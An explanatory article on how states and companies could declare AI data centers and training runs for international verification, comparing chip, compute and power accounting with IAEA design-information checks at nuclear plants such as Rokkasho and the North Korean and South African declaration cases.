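# Declarations and design information for AI data centers and training runs

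## What a declaration has to show before an AI project is left alone

A declaration is a formal statement by a state or company of what it has, has done or plans to do, given to a body that may check it. States have long declared nuclear material and missiles. Several proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would extend the practice to the data centers that house AI chips and to training runs, the long computations that set or change a model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Part of such a declaration is design information, which describes a facility's layout, equipment, capacity and intended use. Inspectors can compare this description with the building itself.

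One argument for AI declarations starts from deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that if one power came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Rivals' options range from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers.

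Such a threat is a problem for harmless projects because an outside observer may not be able to tell them from dangerous ones. A data center that answers customers' questions can use the same chips, in the same kind of building, as one that trains a model meant to give its owner a decisive military lead. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable use, and they see the threat of sabotage as leverage for demanding inspections. The owner of a harmless project would open it to scrutiny, and in return the rival would leave it alone.

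How much this bargain matters depends on what form an attack would take. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of the idea that states should race to build advanced AI, points out that projects might become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of ballistic attack alone, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation". Mistaking a harmless site for a threat would also do far more harm if the response were a missile rather than a power failure. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the theory in terms of projects that states *perceive* as imminent threats to their survival, and a credible declaration could change that perception. Even if the theory is wrong, states that had agreed to limit AI development would need declarations, because neither side would hold back for long without some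 assurance about the other.

### Who declares, and to whom

One party rarely has all the facts about a project. The company that trains a model knows its own code, data and plans. If a cloud operator owns the building and rents out the chips, it knows the size of the installation but may know little about what its tenant computes there. The state where the site is located can compel both to report.

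*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) at the research organization RAND, gives the most detailed framework for such reports. Organizations that own or use large quantities of AI chips would have to declare both the ownership and the use. The paper calls the party that must demonstrate its compliance the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier, terms borrowed from computer security. The Prover can be a company, or a government that answers for the companies on its territory. The Verifier can be a government body or a third party. Under deterrence, the declaration has to convince the rival state, because that state decides whether to attack. An international inspectorate helps only to the extent that the rival believes its findings.

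Overlapping reports help show whom to suspect. A cloud operator or host government that reports a tenant's violation casts suspicion on the tenant, and comes under suspicion itself if it fails to report one it could hardly have missed. Baker and colleagues also note that a party's refusal to cooperate proves nothing directly, but that a regime can presume a violation from it, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does.

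No regime of this kind exists in December 2026, but the United States and China have taken smaller steps. In September the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks. None of these accounts describes a requirement for either country to declare a data center or admit an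 inspector.

Under some domestic rules, developers report on themselves. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board warned in a brief on verifying frontier AI (United Nations, 2025) that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace AI progress deliberately. Engineers have begun to test such tools on a small scale. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware firm Amodo describes its own pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team controls the test plan and publishes failures along with successes. These tests are still a long way from an international inspectorate. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026),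 a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, concludes that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take further research and testing.

### What the declaration contains

A full declaration would cover sites, clusters, planned training runs, datasets and model lineage.

A site is a building or campus that houses AI chips. Its entry gives the location, the layout, the capacity of the power supply and cooling, and the intended use. A cluster is a set of chips networked closely enough to work on one task. One site may hold several clusters, so the owner has to state how many chips of each type belong to each cluster and how they connect. The most thorough version is a chip register, which lists chips by type, number, identifier, location and connection. Baker and colleagues regard a list of individual chips as helpful but not strictly necessary. Their scheme also covers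 large collections of chips that one owner has spread over many places.

The entry for a planned training run lists the cluster, the start date, the expected duration and the amount of computation, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of arithmetic steps. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which adjust a model after its first training, count as training runs because they also change its parameters. Inference, which is running a trained model without changing it, doesn't count as a training run, but the owner still has to account for the chips that do it. A secret training run could otherwise be disguised as a chatbot service.

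Dataset entries describe the data a model learns from. An agreement might prohibit some kinds of data, such as certain biological sequences. Model lineage is the record of the earlier models, data and training runs from which a model descends. Without this record, a developer could disguise a run of 10^26 FLOP as ten smaller runs of 10^25 FLOP, each starting from the previous run's checkpoint (the saved copy of the parameters). The final model would still be the product of all 10^26 FLOP.

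These entries differ in how much they would reveal. An account of use includes model parameters, training data and code, which are an AI company's most valuable property. Baker and colleagues would have companies report these only through technology that protects their contents. One option is a computer that both sides have physically secured, which can take in a large amount of information but output only a small result, such as a pass or a fail. A list of sites and clusters is less useful to a competitor, though an enemy could use it to choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that a similar risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The risk is a stronger objection in a regime that relies on threats against data centers, although a rival able to carry them out has probably already located the largest sites.

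### Correct, complete and compliant

A declaration is correct if every statement in it is true, and complete if nothing that belongs in it is missing. Correctness is easier to test, because the inspector can compare each statement with the building or the record. To test completeness, the inspector has to look for things missing from the declaration without knowing whether there are any.

Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from one by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civilian nuclear plants. Every large use of AI chips is either declared or undeclared, so all of them comply with the rules if every declared use complies and there are no undeclared ones. The framework divides each of these two conditions according to the ways a party could cheat, which gives four checks.

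A company might lie in its declaration, so the Verifier has to establish that the declared uses are accurate, meaning that a model came from the declared code and data, or that outputs came from the declared model. A company might also accurately declare something forbidden, perhaps hoping that nobody will notice, so the Verifier also has to establish that the declared models, data and code have the required properties.

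An owner might run an undeclared job on a declared cluster, so the Verifier has to account for the time of every declared cluster. The owner might also use an undeclared cluster, either in an unlisted hall of a known data center or at a separate site, and the Verifier has to rule that out too.

A party that wants to cheat needs to defeat only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. The probability of detecting a violation is therefore close to the lowest of the four probabilities rather than their average. Suppose that inspectors would catch a false training record nine times in ten but a hidden cluster only three times in ten. A party that knows this will hide a cluster, so inspectors would catch it three times in ten, and spending money on better training records would not improve those odds.

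The rule has an exception when a party splits undeclared computation between clusters. If the limit on undeclared computation were 10^26 FLOP, a party could do 0.6×10^26 in secret on a declared cluster and another 0.6×10^26 on a hidden one, exceeding the limit even though each amount falls below it. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit.

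Required properties are hard to check even when a company is honest, because a Verifier may know exactly which model the company trained and still not know what the model can do. MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements about AI Development* (2026), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes evaluating the capacities of frontier models as an unsolved problem. Baker and colleagues likewise separate compliance with a technical rule, such as a ceiling on FLOP, from whether that rule prevents the harm that worried its drafters. Certification would have the same limitation. It is a finding, on stated evidence and for a limited time, that a declared project is within agreed limits, so it would do little to reassure a rival who thinks those limits are in the wrong place.

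### An example site and two formulas

Baker and colleagues chose to account for chips rather than electricity, which has too many other uses, or algorithms, which take up almost no space. Chip counts are also easy to use in calculations. The example here is a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022. For simplicity, the example assumes that the chips are actual H100s in a single cluster. The site is large but not extreme, since frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025.

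The amount of computation in a training run is:

*FLOP = chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilization × time in seconds*

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the work achieves. Nvidia's datasheet lists a peak of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100, but that figure applies only with sparsity, a technique for skipping zeros in the calculation. Without sparsity, the peak is half as high, about 989 trillion. The site's 100,000 chips therefore have a combined peak of 9.9×10^19 operations a second. At 40% utilization, the site performs about 4×10^19 operations a second and reaches 10^26 FLOP after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

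That total is a useful marker because US reporting rules have used it as a threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, also sets its training limits in FLOP and relies on chip tracking to verify compliance.

The 40% is an assumption. interface's *From Chips to Grids*, a study by a European think tank, puts typical utilization at 30–40% in clusters that serve several clients, which gives only loose guidance for a cluster devoted to one run. The choice of number format matters even more, since an H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A declaration that omitted either detail would leave the length of the run very uncertain:

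| Chips | Number format | Utilization | Operations per second | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 16-bit | 40% | 4.0×10^19 | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 16-bit | 30% | 3.0×10^19 | 39 days |
| 100,000 | 8-bit | 40% | 7.9×10^19 | 15 days |
| 50,000 | 16-bit | 40% | 2.0×10^19 | 59 days |

The second formula estimates electricity:

*site power = chips × power per chip × overhead*

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the example site's chips alone can draw 70 megawatts. The research group Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.82 to account for processors, network switches and other computing equipment, which brings the site's IT power (the power used by all its computing equipment) to about 127 megawatts. Cooling, lighting and losses add to this. Epoch AI puts total power at 1.4 times IT power for frontier AI data centers at peak operation, so the whole site needs about 178 megawatts,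 or 1.8 kilowatts per chip.

The number of chips appears in both formulas, so an inspector can test it against two kinds of evidence. A site declared to have 50,000 H100s, for example, should need at most 89 megawatts. If the electricity meter shows 170, either the building contains far more equipment than declared or its cooling is very inefficient, and the owner has to explain which.

A low reading is harder to interpret. Mytton stresses in *How useful is GPU manufacturer TDP for estimating AI workload energy?* that a manufacturer's power rating is a maximum rather than a measurement. A site that draws 100 megawatts might hold 100,000 partly idle chips or 56,000 running at full load. Operators also sometimes cap the power of each chip to fit more of them within a fixed supply, so a site could hold more chips than the formula suggests without exceeding its expected draw.

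The first formula can be used in a similar way to check the declared length of a run. If the owner declares a single run of 10^26 FLOP on all 100,000 chips, and the cluster is busy for 60 days, the run must have achieved a utilization of just under 20%. That may be true, since training runs do go badly, but at 40% the same 60 days would have been enough for two such runs. Smaller understatements of utilization are harder to challenge. An owner who achieves 40% and declares 30% can claim that a 29-day run took 39 days and use the difference for about 3.3×10^25 FLOP of other work, a third of the declared run. The electricity bill may not reveal this, because cooling, networking and power conversion keep using energy even when the chips are underused, as interface notes.

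An owner who knows the formulas that relate the declared figures can invent figures that agree with one another. Comparing the figures is therefore most useful when at least one comes from a source the owner does not control, such as the grid company's meter.

Neither formula helps with a cluster that nobody has found. The smallest projects covered by Baker and colleagues' scheme use thousands of chips for several months. A hidden cluster of 5,000 H100s would draw about 9 megawatts, little enough to pass for an ordinary industrial load. At 40% utilization, it would perform 1.5×10^25 FLOP in 90 days and take about 19 months to reach 10^26.

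## How nuclear inspectors check a plant against its declared design

An owner has a harder time inventing figures if an inspector can walk through the building with the drawings in hand. The IAEA has had the right to do this at civilian nuclear plants since the 1970s, and its procedure is the closest existing model for inspecting a declared data center. Its inspectors look for diversion, the removal of uranium or plutonium from peaceful use to make weapons. They need to know a plant's design because it determines where material could leave.

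### What a state has to hand over

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons agree to inspections of all their peaceful nuclear material. Their agreements with the IAEA follow a model text, INFCIRC/153, which the agency's Board of Governors approved in 1971. Its paragraphs 42 to 48 cover design information.

Under paragraph 43, the state identifies each facility by its general character, purpose, nominal capacity and location. It describes the layout, including the main equipment and the form, location and flow of nuclear material. It also describes the features that affect accounting, surveillance and containment (the walls, vessels and other barriers that hold material in), and the operator's procedures for measuring and counting material. Paragraph 44 adds the people responsible for the accounts and the safety rules that inspectors must follow. Under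 paragraph 45, the state must report relevant modifications far enough ahead for the agency to adjust its checks.

Article 8 of the IAEA's standard agreement with states limits the agency to requesting the minimum information it needs. If a state considers a drawing particularly sensitive, inspectors have to be prepared to study it on the state's premises. AI companies would probably want the same arrangement for their data center plans.

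States supply most of this information on a standard form, the Design Information Questionnaire, which has a different version for each type of plant. The IAEA's *Design Information Questionnaire* (2024) for reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent reactor fuel to recover its uranium and plutonium, has 39 questions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which collects the form from American operators, estimates that completing it takes 360 hours, or nine working weeks for one person.

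The early questions cover the owner, the operator, the plant's purpose, the construction dates and the number of shifts. The operator attaches drawings of the fences, entrances, storage areas and the routes that nuclear material follows. The operator also lists design capacity and expected annual throughput separately. Inspectors can use the difference, because a plant expected to run well below its capacity has room for undeclared work.

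Later questions are much more detailed. The operator describes each waste stream, the containers, the recycling of material within the plant and the amounts left in pipes and vessels. Every measurement point needs its own sheet with 19 entries, including the sampling method, equipment calibration and expected errors. The operator also explains how these errors combine into an overall uncertainty for the plant. The last part of the form covers decommissioning, including how the operator will remove or disable essential equipment.

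A completed form describes the plant in enough detail to reveal its weak points. ONR's *Research and Power Reactors Design Information Questionnaire* (2026), the version that Britain's nuclear regulator uses for reactors, has 59 questions and requires drawings of the core, the fuel stores and the refuelling machines. Each copy is marked "highly confidential", and the recipient must sign for it.

### What the information is for

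Paragraph 46 of INFCIRC/153 lists the uses of design information, and most of them concern accounting. The IAEA divides a plant into material balance areas, zones for which it can measure what enters, what leaves and what remains. For each area and each period, the calculation is:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

A result near zero is reassuring only if the measurements are good enough. For plutonium, the goal is to detect the diversion of 8 kilograms, about enough for one bomb, within a month and with 95% confidence, according to *Report of the Workshop on Nuclear Facility Design Information Examination and Verification* (Durst, Metcalf and colleagues, 2009). The report is the most detailed account of how inspectors use design information. It came from a meeting at Idaho National Laboratory, and many of the participants had been IAEA inspectors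 or had helped with such checks.

Large plants make this difficult. Suppose a plant handles 1,000 kilograms of plutonium between two stocktakings and can measure it only to within 1%. The balance is uncertain by 10 kilograms, so inspectors can't tell from the balance alone whether someone has taken 8. They use the drawings to divide the plant into smaller areas, to choose the key measurement points where they will measure flows and stocks, and to decide where a seal on a hatch or a camera over a doorway could cover what the measurements would miss.

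Inspectors trace every entry, exit, duct and transfer system in the plant, because someone could divert material through any that bypasses a measurement point. When construction ends, they review all the instruments, seals and cameras together and consider whether an operator could defeat them.

INFCIRC/153 also allows the IAEA, at a state's request, to draw a special balance area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Inspectors can then account for the material that goes in and comes out without learning everything about the step.

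### From the paper check to the last visit

The check starts with a desk review, in which the Facility Officer, the IAEA official responsible for the plant, compares the questionnaire with engineering drawings, test data, photographs and magazine articles. If the answers are incomplete or inconsistent, the officer sends questions to the operator through the national authority. The officer also writes a verification plan for each phase of the plant's life, from before construction to decommissioning. Durst and colleagues list 16 kinds of activity that a plan can include, among them checks of the building, its utilities, its equipment and the accounts, and searches for signs of undeclared operation.

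Inspectors compare the plant with its declared design on site, a process called design information verification. They confirm the location with satellite positioning and sometimes with satellite images. They measure the outside of the building with tape measures and laser distance meters, and compare its footprint with those of similar plants to roughly estimate its capacity. Inside, they look especially closely at connecting hallways, pipe trenches, basements and mezzanines, where an operator could extend the process out of sight. They prefer to check the site's layout during construction because it is much harder afterwards.

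While examining the design, the IAEA also lists the plant's essential equipment. This list covers the equipment, systems and structures that the plant needs for its declared operation, and anything else that could affect its function, capability or stock of nuclear material. For example, an inspector can use the outside dimensions of a process vessel to estimate how much it can handle. On later visits, inspectors compare the plant with the list, and a new vessel or a missing pump needs an explanation. The list is useful only if it is current, and Durst and colleagues recommended that the IAEA update its lists.

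Inspectors return at least once a year, usually at the annual stocktaking, to check a limited number of objectives from the plan rather than repeat the whole verification. Before the reforms of the 1990s, the IAEA rarely used its right to re-verify a design, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history from Brookhaven National Laboratory.

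The IAEA's right to verify a plant's design continues after the plant closes, since an operator could start it up again. The right ends only when the IAEA considers the plant decommissioned for safeguards purposes. In 2007, 949 facilities and other locations were under safeguards or held safeguarded material. Durst and colleagues estimated that about 30 of them were under construction or starting up, and that there were about 250 designated inspectors.

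### When the state has to report

INFCIRC/153 requires states to provide design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters a new plant. The exact deadline is set under Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements, a more technical document that the IAEA negotiates with each state. Under the original Code 3.1, states were normally to submit a completed questionnaire no later than 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived. In practice, they sent it between 30 and 180 days before.

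By then the plant was nearly finished, and inspectors could no longer see many details of its construction. A more serious gap, according to Rosenthal and colleagues, was that a state could secretly build an entire plant it never intended to declare and still be in compliance until shortly before it brought in nuclear material, so anyone who found the plant half built would have had no violation to report.

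The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program in 1991 made states more willing to close this gap. That November, the IAEA's staff proposed that states should supply preliminary design information as soon as they decided to build. Germany, supported by Cuba, Canada and Egypt, objected that it would be hard to tell so early which information was relevant. India and Zaire thought early plans were too trivial and too expensive to collect. Bulgaria noted that foreign companies sometimes helped to design a plant and would have to consent. Brazil, speaking also for Argentina, suggested a compromise in which states would report in stages, and the Board approved a staged version in February 1992.

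The IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (2017), the agency's model text, contains the modified rule. As an example, take a state that decides in January 2030 to build a plant, starts construction in January 2032 and receives its first nuclear material in January 2040:

| Version of Code 3.1 | What the state provides | Deadline | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Completed questionnaire | 180 days before nuclear material arrives | July 2039 |
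| Modified | Preliminary design information | On deciding to build or authorizing construction | January 2030 |
| Modified | Questionnaire based on construction plans | 180 days before construction starts | July 2031 |
| Modified | Questionnaire based on the finished plant | 180 days before nuclear material arrives | July 2039 |

The modified rule gives the IAEA nine and a half more years of notice in this example. It also makes a secret construction site a violation in itself. A state also has to report a significant modification to an existing plant as soon as it decides to make one, and supply details of the finished work later. The Board asked states to follow the new timing while they amended their Subsidiary Arrangements, which left room for a later dispute with Iran over which version applied.

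Early notice also lets designers plan for inspectors' equipment. According to the Board's 1992 paper, the best time to make room for it is while the design is preliminary and easy to change. The IAEA now promotes this practice as safeguards by design. *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, the IAEA's 2019 guide for designers and operators, lists the main aims as avoiding expensive retrofits and delays and making inspections more effective. The practice is voluntary and adds no new legal requirements.

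### Rokkasho: checking the pipes before the concrete

The Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan shows how much work it can take to check a plant against its declared design. In 2009 it was the only large commercial reprocessing plant entirely under IAEA safeguards. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) draws lessons for safeguards by design from experience at Rokkasho and at earlier plants going back to West Valley in the United States.

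Rokkasho's owner, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, began discussing the plant with the IAEA in the late 1980s. In the mid-1990s, inspectors examined the drawings at the company's office in Tokyo. The files stayed on a computer in a protective enclosure, which both the IAEA and the Japanese authorities had sealed. At this stage, inspectors mainly checked whether the drawings were consistent with the declared function and capacity. They also looked for routes someone could use to remove material, especially from the spent fuel pond and the first stages of processing.

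The inspectors then moved to the construction site. Durst and colleagues date the groundbreaking to 1996, but NucNet, a nuclear news agency, reported in 2020 that the plant had been under construction for nearly three decades, which implies an earlier start. Many of the process buildings have up to four basement levels. Inspectors checked the depth of the excavations before the builders poured the concrete, when an extra level would still have been easy to see. They visited about every three months at first, then monthly once the builders began installing pipes and vessels.

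Checking the pipes was urgent because a hidden branch could carry plutonium solution around a measurement point. The accounts would show no loss, since the missing material would never have passed the instrument. Inspectors can't see a pipe once it is inside a concrete wall. Even visible pipes become hard to check after the plant starts, because spent fuel makes many of the process cells (the shielded rooms that contain the equipment) too radioactive to enter.

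Inspectors also had to see the inside of the vessels and watch the operator calibrate them. Calibration produces a curve that relates the level of liquid in a vessel to the liquid's volume, and later estimates of the vessel's contents depend on that curve. An error or deliberate distortion in the curve would make the accounts inaccurate for years. The operator recalibrates the instruments annually, but Durst and colleagues consider the initial calibration the most important because the vessels are hard to reach afterwards.

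Until 2002, the inspectors at Rokkasho used tape measures, laser distance meters, Polaroid cameras and sketch pads. These were adequate for walls and basements but not for rooms packed with pipes, so the European Commission's Joint Research Centre adapted a laser surveying instrument for the IAEA. The instrument sweeps an infrared beam around the room and uses the reflections to calculate the distance to each point the beam hits. A computer assembles the points into a three-dimensional model precise to about 1 millimeter. A scan usually takes less than five minutes. The instrument's range was 50 meters at first and later 80.

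Inspectors check that the model from the first scan matches the design drawings, and in 2009 they still did this by eye. When they scan the cell again on a later visit, software compares the new model with the old one and colors the surfaces that have moved, appeared or disappeared, with a tolerance of 1 centimeter or less. The software detects only changes since the first scan, so it will not mark an undeclared pipe that was already there and that the inspector failed to notice when checking the drawings.

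The scanner had other limits. Solid objects block the beam, so inspectors had to scan a crowded cell from several positions and merge the results. This took considerable time and depended on careful notes of where the instrument had stood. Builders worked around the clock, and their scaffolding and tarpaulins often got in the way. Many inspectors had no training in reading engineering drawings. A newer model of the scanner cost $150,000 to $200,000. The IAEA owned three older ones, including one that stayed at Rokkasho. It had trained about 40 inspectors to use them, but as many as 10 had since left.

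The scans also raised a secrecy problem because they were almost as detailed as photographs and showed proprietary equipment. The inspectors analyzed them in their office at the plant, and the operator and the Japanese authorities watched to make sure that no inspector took a hard disk back to Vienna. Durst and colleagues thought that secrecy concerns could limit the scanner's use elsewhere.

A laser scanner cannot detect a pipe inside a wall. By 2009, American laboratories had combined the scanner with a gamma-ray camera, which located a concealed radioactive source one meter long in a laboratory test, but a measurement took between 30 minutes and several hours. Ground-penetrating radar had found waste drums under the desert soil at Hanford, a former US plutonium site, though its performance depended heavily on the soil. Both methods needed further development before inspectors could use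 them routinely for this purpose.

Laser scanning has since become more established. *A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification* (Sanchez-Belenguer, Wolfart and colleagues, 2025) describes its use since 2014 at Onkalo, Finland's underground repository for spent fuel. After workers excavate a section of tunnel, inspectors scan it with a precise stationary instrument and add the scan to a reference model. On later visits, they check for changes with a mobile scanner, which covers the tunnels more efficiently.

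### What carries over to a data center

Inspectors can infer a great deal about a nuclear plant's use from its design because pipes, vessels and shielding are specific to a process and hard to alter. A reprocessing plant can't become a reactor, and once its cells are radioactive, even a small change to the pipes is a major job. A data center is much more general-purpose. Technicians can replace the chips in a rack without altering the building, and an operator can switch them from inference to training by changing the software. An inspector who confirms a data center's design therefore learns roughly how much computing the site could support, but very little about what its owner computes.

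Inspectors could search a data center for hidden rooms in almost the same way as a nuclear plant. They could compare floor plans with the finished building, look for undeclared basements and scan the halls for walls that have moved. Unlike parts of Rokkasho, a data hall never becomes too radioactive to enter, so inspectors could return to any room they had doubts about, provided the agreement gave them access. Hidden racks need electricity and cooling, so inspectors could also follow the cables and coolant pipes from the main supply and check that every branch ends at declared equipment. As at a nuclear plant, these checks would not reveal a separate site that the state had never declared.

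A data center's closest equivalent to process vessels is its power and cooling equipment. Its essential equipment list could include the transformers, backup generators, chillers, pumps and main network switches. These are all large or easy to identify, and replacing the biggest ones takes planning. Inspectors could compare this equipment with the declared number of chips before the site draws any power. If the example site had power and cooling for 100,000 H100s but its owner declared only 50,000, the owner might be planning to expand. A regime could then require a new declaration before any more chips arrived.

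A data center limited to a fixed number of megawatts can still gain computing capacity. If a later chip did twice as much work for the same electricity, the owner could replace the H100s and have the equivalent of 200,000 H100s without changing the electrical equipment. A nuclear plant's capacity doesn't grow this way while its vessels stay the same size. Inspectors would have to recalculate a data center's capacity whenever its chips changed, so the equipment list would need to include the chips as well.

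Early notice would also work for data centers. A state could declare a data center when a company decides to build it, then add detail before construction and again before the chips are switched on. Inspectors could use these declarations to schedule construction visits and to decide what to look for in satellite images and permits. Early notice would also leave time to include electricity meters, network monitors and places for seals in the design, which is cheaper than shutting down a finished hall to install them. AI companies would no doubt object, as governments did in 1992, that early plans are vague and often change. Reporting in stages was a reasonable answer to that objection then, and it would be for data centers too.

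Requiring notice of modifications is harder to apply to data centers. The UK government (2026), in a draft amendment to its nuclear safeguards rules, singles out changes in a plant's purpose, type or design capacity. A similar rule for data centers could cover a major replacement of chips, which involves orders, deliveries and weeks of work. It would be much less effective for a change of purpose, because an operator can decide on a training run and start it the same day. There may be no construction work to see, and inspectors who visit once a year would probably miss the run.

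Laser scanning would be less useful in a data hall than in a process cell. It could show an added row of racks or a new cable tray, but however precise it was, it couldn't tell one chip from another inside identical cases. Technicians also replace equipment constantly, so scans would show so many innocent changes that inspectors might stop looking into them. Inspectors would learn more by opening a sample of servers and reading the chips' identifiers.

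Network cables are harder to change than software but easier to change than pipes. Chips have to exchange data quickly to train a large model, so a hall with few fast links between its racks is poorly suited to a large run. Inspectors could trace these links much as they traced pipes at Rokkasho, but a technician can add a cable far more easily than a builder can add a pipe behind concrete. If an agreement depended on keeping two clusters unconnected, inspectors would need seals or cameras on the connection points between visits.

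The material balance is the hardest part of the nuclear method to copy. Diverted plutonium leaves a shortfall that can show up at the next stocktaking. Chips can be counted in the same way, but computation leaves no stock behind. If a cluster trains an undeclared model for a month and then returns to its declared work, every chip will still be in place when the inspectors arrive. The special balance area around a secret process also loses much of its value, because the electricity that enters and the heat that leaves can be the same whether the chips were training a model or running one. To find out which they did, inspectors would need measurements or records from that month.

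## When nuclear declarations came late or left something out

A state that accepts full IAEA inspections must first list all the nuclear material it already holds. No inspector watched the state produce it, so the IAEA has no earlier measurements to compare with the list. Inspectors have to work out what was produced from the material, the plant and whatever records the operator kept. South Africa submitted its first declaration in October 1991 and North Korea in May 1992, and the two cases ended very differently.

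### North Korea: plutonium with the wrong history

North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, far less than a bomb would need. It said all of it came from one campaign in 1990, when a nearly finished plant at Yongbyon reprocessed spent fuel from a small reactor. Inspections began in May 1992. By July the results no longer fitted this account, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

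Albright recounts in *Presentations by David Albright* that inspectors had sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste, and had wiped surfaces near the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. The make-up of plutonium depends on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor, and North Korea's plutonium did not match the fuel history it had declared. The plutonium and the waste didn't match each other either, although they supposedly came from the same campaign. Inspectors compared this to finding one red glove and one yellow one, which meant that the other half of each pair had to be somewhere else. Albright doubts that traditional safeguards would have revealed the discrepancies.

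Plutonium also carries a kind of clock. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the count starts again from zero. For the first few years after separation:

*americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 ≈ 2^(years ÷ 14.3) − 1*

The ratio is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. Traces from a single campaign in 1990 should all have given about the same age, but the IAEA's results pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

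The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but not by how much. The IAEA told North Korea that the missing plutonium might amount to "grams or kilograms". Waste from the other campaigns could have narrowed the range, and American satellite images had drawn attention to two places at Yongbyon that might contain it. IAEA officials briefly visited one in September 1992 and saw what looked like a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that it had a level below ground. The other site was across the road from a waste store that North Korea had shown to inspectors. Workers covered and landscaped the site that autumn, according to the Director General's account for the IAEA.

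North Korea had earlier invited IAEA officials to see any site, declared or not. When the officials asked to return and take samples, the minister responsible replied that sampling would not be "normal" on such a visit. His government then objected that the sites were military and that the request relied on intelligence from a third party. The IAEA answered that a site's military status did not exempt it from inspection. It added that it could not ignore the intelligence, because its own samples had cast doubt on the declaration. An AI inspectorate that depended on a rival's satellites or spies would face the same objection, and would need some evidence of its own to answer it.

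On 9 February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection. The IAEA can make one if it considers the information from a state, including the results of routine inspections, inadequate for its task. It can involve more visits than usual or access to places outside the routine inspections. The state still has to agree to the extra access. If it refuses, the IAEA's Board can declare the access essential and urgent and call on the state to grant it, but inspectors can't force their way in.

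The Board did this on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect, as WISE International notes, but the special inspection never took place. In 1994 the operator unloaded the reactor's fuel without letting inspectors set aside the rods they needed to reconstruct the reactor's history. A decade later, the IAEA (2002) still could not verify the 1992 declaration, and in 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear weapon.

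The IAEA based its finding of non-compliance on the refusal of access, since it never established how much plutonium was missing. An AI agreement would also need to treat refusing access as non-compliance. Otherwise, an owner whose records contradicted each other could avoid such a finding by no longer answering questions.

### South Africa: old logs and open doors

South Africa ran a pilot enrichment plant without international inspection from the 1970s until February 1990. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the plant produced uranium enriched enough for weapons. After South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, the IAEA's member states asked the agency to check whether the country's first declaration was complete. The government offered inspectors access to any place at any time, within reason, including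 places it had not declared.

The main test was a balance for the pilot plant's whole working life:

*uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the tails + losses*

The tails are the depleted uranium left over from enrichment. They contain only a little uranium-235 per tonne, but there are a lot of them, so small errors matter. If a plant has 300 tonnes of tails and the estimate of their uranium-235 content is off by 0.01 percentage points, the balance is off by 30 kilograms, which is more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

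At first the balance seemed to show a discrepancy. Inspectors used the operator's daily logs to work out how the plant had run, including a long stoppage after a chemical reaction inside it in 1979. They also interviewed people who had worked there. They eventually concluded that, given the uncertainties, the declared material was consistent with what the plant could have made.

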